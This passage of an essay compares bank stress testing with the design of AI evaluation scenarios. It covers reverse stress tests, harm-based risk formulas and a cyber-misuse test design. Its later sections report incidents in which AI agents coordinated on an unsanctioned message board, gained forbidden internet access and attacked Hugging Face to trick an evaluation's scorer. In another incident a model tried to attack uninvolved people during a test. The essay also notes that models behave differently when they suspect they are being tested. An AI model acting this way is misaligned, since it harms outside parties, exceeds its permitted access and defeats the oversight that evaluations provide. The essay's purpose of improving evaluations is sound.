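The formula gives only the most likely scenario, although others may be almost as likely. In the example, a 7-point rise in unemployment with a 25 percent fall in house prices is about 60 percent as likely as the formula's scenario. Glasserman and colleagues warn that relying on a single scenario can mislead, even if it is the most likely one. Hurlin and colleagues therefore collect every scenario that causes the chosen loss and is nearly as likely as the most likely one. This matters most when losses are nonlinear, because two very different crises can then be about equally likely.

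However, their definition of the loss mistakenly treats the ECB's 3-percentage-point fall in the capital ratio as a 3 percent reduction. For a bank with a ratio of 15 percent, this sets the threshold at 14.55 percent instead of 12 percent, so a much milder crisis would reach it. The mistake is easy to fix because the method works with any threshold.

The covariance matrix is a bigger problem. If the variables follow a normal distribution, the invented bank has about a 1 in 3,800 chance of losing 6 points or more. With a correlation of zero, the chance would be about 1 in 90,000, and with a correlation of 0.9, about 1 in 1,000. The most plausible scenario happens to stay the same in all three cases. But if house prices are twice as variable as the bank assumed, unemployment rises only 3.4 points in that scenario and house prices fall 43 percent.

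Severe crises are rare, so the estimates are likely to be bad. One commenter told the Federal Reserve Board in its 2013 consultation that relationships seen in normal times may not hold under stress. The Fed rejected a probability-based scenario partly because the odds depend on the model, and the same objection applies to the distances here. Breuer and colleagues say their search overcomes the bias towards past crises. It considers combinations that have never occurred, but they still judge the plausibility of those combinations from historical data.

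Glasserman and colleagues avoid estimating the matrix by averaging the market moves from past periods in which a portfolio lost at least L. For typical market data, they then scale the average down by 14 to 20 percent, because the average large loss is more extreme than the most likely one. But a bank that has never lost that much has no periods to average and can only extrapolate from smaller losses.

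Managers may also be reluctant to describe how their own bank could collapse, though the evidence for this is indirect. When US supervisors consulted on their guidance, three commenters doubted the value of studying such extreme scenarios, according to the Federal Register. Another feared that a bad result would lead directly to a demand for more capital, and some wanted assurance that supervisors would not use the results to criticize banks. The agencies replied that a result would not necessarily require immediate action, but they did not promise to ignore it. The ECB's approach avoids part of this problem because managers must explain how a 3-point loss could happen, so they cannot dismiss it as impossible.

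### Working back from harm in AI

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending payments or running code. It can combine its tools in more ways than anyone could list, so evaluators who start by writing scenarios may miss the dangerous ones. Starting from a harm narrows the search to circumstances that would be enough to cause it. However, this method doesn't help with kinds of harm that nobody has imagined.

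Many risk models also start from a specified harm, but they estimate its probability and size along a given route. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula that banks use for expected loan losses, which multiplies the chance of default by the share of the loan lost and the amount owed. For an AI agent, it becomes:

**Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius**

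The blast radius is how much the action can affect. Suppose a company uses ten agents to pay its invoices. Each agent has access to $2 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of paying a fraudster, which would permanently lose the company half of that money. The expected loss is $1,000 a year per agent, or $10,000 in total, which the company could easily afford.

A reverse test of the same company starts from a loss that would bankrupt it, say $10 million. All ten agents would have to fail in the same year. If they fail independently, the chance is so small that the company can ignore it. If they all run on the same AI model and a single trick fools them all, the chance could be close to 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is $10,000 in both cases, so a company that looked only at that figure would miss the higher risk of bankruptcy when the agents share a model.

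Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the Federal Reserve System, center their argument on shared dependence on one model. They show that adding agents built on the same model does not reduce the common risk. Their numbers are only illustrative, and they say the main open problem is fitting the formulas to real data. They also conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, but this rests on their assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action. That assumption would fail at a company where a person checks every large payment before it goes out.

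Expected harm is still useful for deciding how much to spend on routine safeguards. A reverse test is better at finding ruinous combinations of events, and much of the work can be done without estimating probabilities. AI companies may be as reluctant as banks to describe their own disasters, which is a reason for an outside body to choose the harm that the test starts from, as the ECB chose the loss for banks.

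### What remains without a covariance matrix

Banks can estimate a covariance matrix from decades of economic data, but nobody has a comparable record of how often skilled attackers, stolen passwords and failed safeguards occur together in AI disasters. The statistical methods that assume less about the data don't solve this, because Glasserman and colleagues' method needs past losses of the relevant size, and even the least restrictive version of Sparviero and Viola's method uses historical observations.

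Evaluators can still define the failure, L, and they can measure the sensitivities, a, more directly than a bank can. A bank cannot raise unemployment to see what happens to its loans, but an evaluator can run an AI system with and without a safeguard, or with more attempts, and compare the results. In the banking example, L and a are enough to find every combination of unemployment and house prices that produces a 6-point loss. The bank needs the covariance matrix only to choose among them.

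However, AI evaluators need to test combinations directly, because the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. A hacking tool may be useless without a password and very dangerous with one. Breuer and colleagues found that risks in loan portfolios can interact in a similar way, with changes in two variables together doing more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

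Evaluators can also partly rank the routes to failure by plausibility. Suppose a model can break into a test network with ten hours of expert help, with two hours of help and a stolen password, or with five hours of help and the same password. The five-hour route is less plausible than the two-hour one because it requires everything the two-hour route does and more. But evaluators cannot say whether an attacker is more likely to have ten hours of expert help or two hours and a password. They would have to rely on the judgment of security experts rather than on measured frequencies.

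They may not need that answer to act. If both remaining routes depend on the model reaching an administrator account, blocking its access to that account closes both.

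## Designing AI evaluation scenarios in the same way

Others have already compared AI testing with bank stress testing, but their comparisons offer little help with writing scenarios. Several parts of the Fed's method could carry over to AI, though evaluators would have to guess many of the numbers that the Fed takes from past recessions.

### Existing proposals

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on eight case studies of testing in other fields, including aviation, medicines and banking. It calls for a detailed specification of what each test measures, common technical standards, and interpretable results. It doesn't cover who should write an AI scenario or how severe the scenario should be.

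Microsoft groups bank stress testing with cybersecurity as fields where tests may serve more to give insight into risk than to trigger enforcement. That description fits the ECB's 2026 exercise better than the Fed's test, which normally sets a binding capital requirement. An AI test can use a speculative scenario if it only informs the regulator, but if the test can keep a product off the market, the developer will challenge the scenario's numbers.

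Law professor Kathryn Judge's case study, *The Evolving Use of Bank Stress Tests*, explains why supervisors could be so demanding in 2009. The economy was already in crisis, so they could build the scenario from hardships everyone could see. Congress had also given the Treasury $700 billion, which backed its promise of capital for the weaker banks. Judge argues that regulators hesitate to run a public test that might reveal bad news unless they can contain the fallout. A speech reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) also attributes much of the first test's success to the government backstop.

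An AI regulator would have neither advantage. Most of the disasters it would want to test for have never happened, and there is no equivalent of the $700 billion for a model that fails.

Some people draw a different lesson from banking: the details of AI tests should be kept secret so that developers cannot build a model to pass them. Before 2008, credit rating agencies helped design mortgage securities that they then rated as safe. Secrecy might prevent something similar in AI, but evaluators would still have to decide what the test should contain. The Fed has moved towards disclosing more about its own stress tests.

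### What could carry over

Five parts of the Fed's method have possible counterparts in AI testing. Most of these comparisons are inferences from banking practice, and nobody has developed them into a proposal.

| Bank practice | Possible AI counterpart | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario for all large banks | The same attacker and target for every developer | Partly Microsoft, which asks for standardized tests |
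| Published design rule | A public method for setting the attacker's resources | Inference |
| Minimum severity | A level of resources that the attacker always has | Inference |
| Narrative with numbers | An account of the attack with fixed hours, money and tools | Partly Microsoft, which asks for detailed specifications |
| Salient risks added each year | New kinds of incident added as they appear | Inference |

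A common scenario makes results comparable. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* recommends testing all banks at the same time and consistently, and American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* notes that investors can then compare banks on the same terms. If each AI developer imagined its own attacker, the results would be as hard to compare as those of the trading banks that chose their own market shocks in 2009 and 2011.

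A supervisor would first have to separate the scenario from the thing it tests. In banking, the recession is the scenario, and the test shows how the bank's loans hold up in it. An AI developer's safeguards are more like the loans than the recession, because the developer chose them and the test should show whether they are good enough, although AI evaluators usually count them as part of the scenario. A common scenario would therefore specify the same attacker and target for every developer, and each developer would be tested with its own safeguards. To make the test harsher, the supervisor could assume that the most important safeguard fails, much as the Fed makes some banks assume that their biggest trading counterparty defaults.

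A single scenario has drawbacks too. The American Banker opinion article *Bank stress tests are too important to be left to regulators* argues that using one encourages banks to assess threats in the same way and to tailor their portfolios to the test. AI developers might likewise train their models to refuse the one attack in the scenario and neglect other attacks. Changing the scenario each year would help, though the Fed has found this hard to sustain. Jerome Powell, then its chair, said in 2019 that the tests should vary from year to year and explore "even quite unlikely scenarios", but Tarullo (2024), a former Fed governor, described the process as routine and predictable.

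A published rule also has to be easy to change. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used a published stress test model that it hardly updated, and both companies kept passing until shortly before the government took them over.

A minimum severity would keep the test from getting easier after a quiet year, as the Fed's unemployment floor does in a boom. Fixed quantities would keep evaluators from interpreting "a moderately skilled attacker" differently. The narrative would help them fill in details the numbers don't cover, such as whether the attacker cares about getting caught.

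### A cyber-misuse example

Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether a model could help someone take control of a mid-sized company's network. Evaluators build a copy of such a network and hire people to attack it with the model's help. The values here are invented:

| | Baseline | Severe | Evidence for the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill | Some IT training | Experienced professional | Good: investigators have studied both kinds of attacker, and evaluators can hire similar people |
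| Time | One week | Three months | Fair: investigators can often work out how long an intrusion lasted, but AI may change this |
| Budget for AI use | $1,000 | $1 million | Prices are public, but the severe figure is a guess |
| Model access | One ordinary account | 1,000 agents at once | Developers can see ordinary use, but the severe figure is mostly a guess |
| Safeguards | Working as released | Main misuse filter fails | Evaluators can measure the filter in tests, but its failure rate in real attacks is a guess |

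The baseline scenario rests on better evidence because it describes common conditions. The Fed takes its baseline from economic forecasts, and an AI supervisor could take one from the misuse that developers and security companies already see.

The severe column as a whole is harder to justify than any single row suggests. Suppose each of the five severe values applies to 1 in 10 serious attacks. If they are independent, all five occur together in 1 attack in 100,000. If they nearly always occur together, as they might for a well-staffed, well-funded government hacking team, the figure is close to 1 in 10. Nobody has the data to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

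A stronger attacker can also make the scenario a worse test of the model. Suppose attackers with some IT training break in once in 20 attempts without AI and seven times with it, while professionals break in 14 times without AI and 16 times with it. The model adds six break-ins for the weaker attackers but only two for the professionals, and an increase of two could easily be chance. Evaluators would need to run each version of the scenario with and without the model. They should probably also test a less skilled attacker who has the large budget and no filter to get past, since the model might make the most difference there.

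### Plausible extremes without a record

The Fed could look at nine recessions, four of them severe, before choosing its range for unemployment. The closest thing to a severe episode in AI happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation group METR and a contractor for Redwood Research, describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

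The cyber-misuse scenario would have missed this incident because it starts with a human attacker, and no human directed this attack. Giving the scenario's attacker a larger budget or more skill would not have helped, just as a higher unemployment peak would not have exposed the problem at Silicon Valley Bank.

The evaluation's difficulty contributed to the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved correctly. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and as they put in more effort, some tried riskier strategies.

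AI evaluators have to run the system they are testing, and an impossible task may lead it to harm people outside the test. A severe scenario therefore needs stronger containment than a mild one, and the agents need an acceptable way to give up. Bank supervisors do not face this danger because their scenarios exist only on paper. A bank scenario that is far too harsh produces a misleading result and perhaps an excessive capital requirement.

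The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, also had an incident that month. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that during one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the task. Two incidents in one month, both in the same kind of evaluation, show that such things can happen, but they are a poor basis for estimating how bad the next one could be.

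AI also lacks a summary variable like unemployment. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. A supervisor could set a severe scenario at twice the current time horizon. However, the time horizon measures an ability that may or may not cause damage, whereas unemployment measures damage to the economy and directly affects whether borrowers repay their loans. The time horizon also does not show how many people will misuse a model or whether its safeguards will work.

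AI abilities also change while people are still writing the scenario. In August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40 percent by the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The Fed's 2026 stress test took eight months from proposed scenario to results. At that pace, an AI supervisor could end up testing models with a scenario designed for much weaker ones.

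Most forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, did so the most, and that AI experts did too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

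Todd describes *AI 2027* as an especially aggressive scenario, but it was one of the most accurate forecasts. Events moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it predicted. A supervisor who had taken the consensus as the baseline and *AI 2027* as the severe case would have found the severe case closer to reality. Yet most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI's harms may therefore lag well behind its abilities, so a scenario writer has to estimate the two separately.

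A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. A bank's loans don't perform better because someone is testing them, although a bank that knows the scenario can rearrange its holdings. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5.

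### What would play the part of capital

In its stress test, the Fed expresses both a bank's projected loss and the remedy in points of capital. If the projected loss grows by 2 points, the bank's buffer generally rises by 2 points. AI evaluation has no common unit for failures and fixes. A developer could add another filter, but nobody would know whether it made up for a given number of break-ins until evaluators ran the test again.

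A developer could hold a reserve or buy insurance to compensate victims. Compensation would work for a stolen payment but much less well for a leaked medical record or a death.

Spare safeguards may be the closest counterpart to capital. A bank with enough capital can take a large loss and keep operating. Similarly, a developer with enough spare safeguards could lose its best one and still have a safe model. The severe version of the cyber-misuse scenario would test for this. If the model failed the test, the developer would have to add an independent safeguard or restrict access to the model.

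A developer can also decide not to release a model, whereas a bank cannot take back the loans it has made. This partly answers Judge's concern about bad news, because a poor result for an unreleased model gives the public less reason to panic. But refusing release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI had kept for internal use. Refusing release also doesn't help once the public has downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make it work).

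Even a well-chosen scenario achieves little without a remedy for the weaknesses it exposes. *Stress Testing Governance* (Van Loo, 2022) describes how US agencies rehearsed a pandemic spreading from China the year before Covid-19, and a hurricane hitting New Orleans months before Katrina. Both scenarios closely matched what followed, but Van Loo finds that such exercises too often did little to improve readiness.

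### Making better guesses

Past attacks that did not use AI can help designers decide how large a scenario's losses should be. The White House estimated that the NotPetya malware caused more than $10 billion of damage in 2017, so losses on that scale are plausible. These attacks are less useful for estimating how fast an AI attack would move, because attackers in 2017 could not run a thousand AI agents at once.

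Precursor abilities, the skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous, give a more direct warning. If a break-in takes four steps and current models can manage three, a supervisor can write a scenario in which the next model manages the fourth. But someone still has to recognize the warning. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

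Supervisors could also collect structured estimates from experts, a method called expert elicitation, and add a safety margin for their tendency to underestimate progress. The margin might have to be large. A margin of one year would have been too small for Todd's forecasts. For the end of 2026, he predicted 32 percent on FrontierMath and 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but the actual scores were already 40 and 53 percent at the end of 2025. He also predicted 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI came close to that more than three years early.

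A three-year margin would be expensive, because developers would have to guard against abilities that their models might not have for years. It would also be based on only 18 months of forecasts. A supervisor could limit the cost by using the three-year margin to decide what to test and a smaller one to decide which safeguards to require immediately.

The Fed also uses judgment to choose salient risks, but it adds them to a recession whose severity is based mostly on history. An AI supervisor would have to use judgment to set the severity of its scenarios as well as to choose the added risks, and would probably need to revise both more than once a year.
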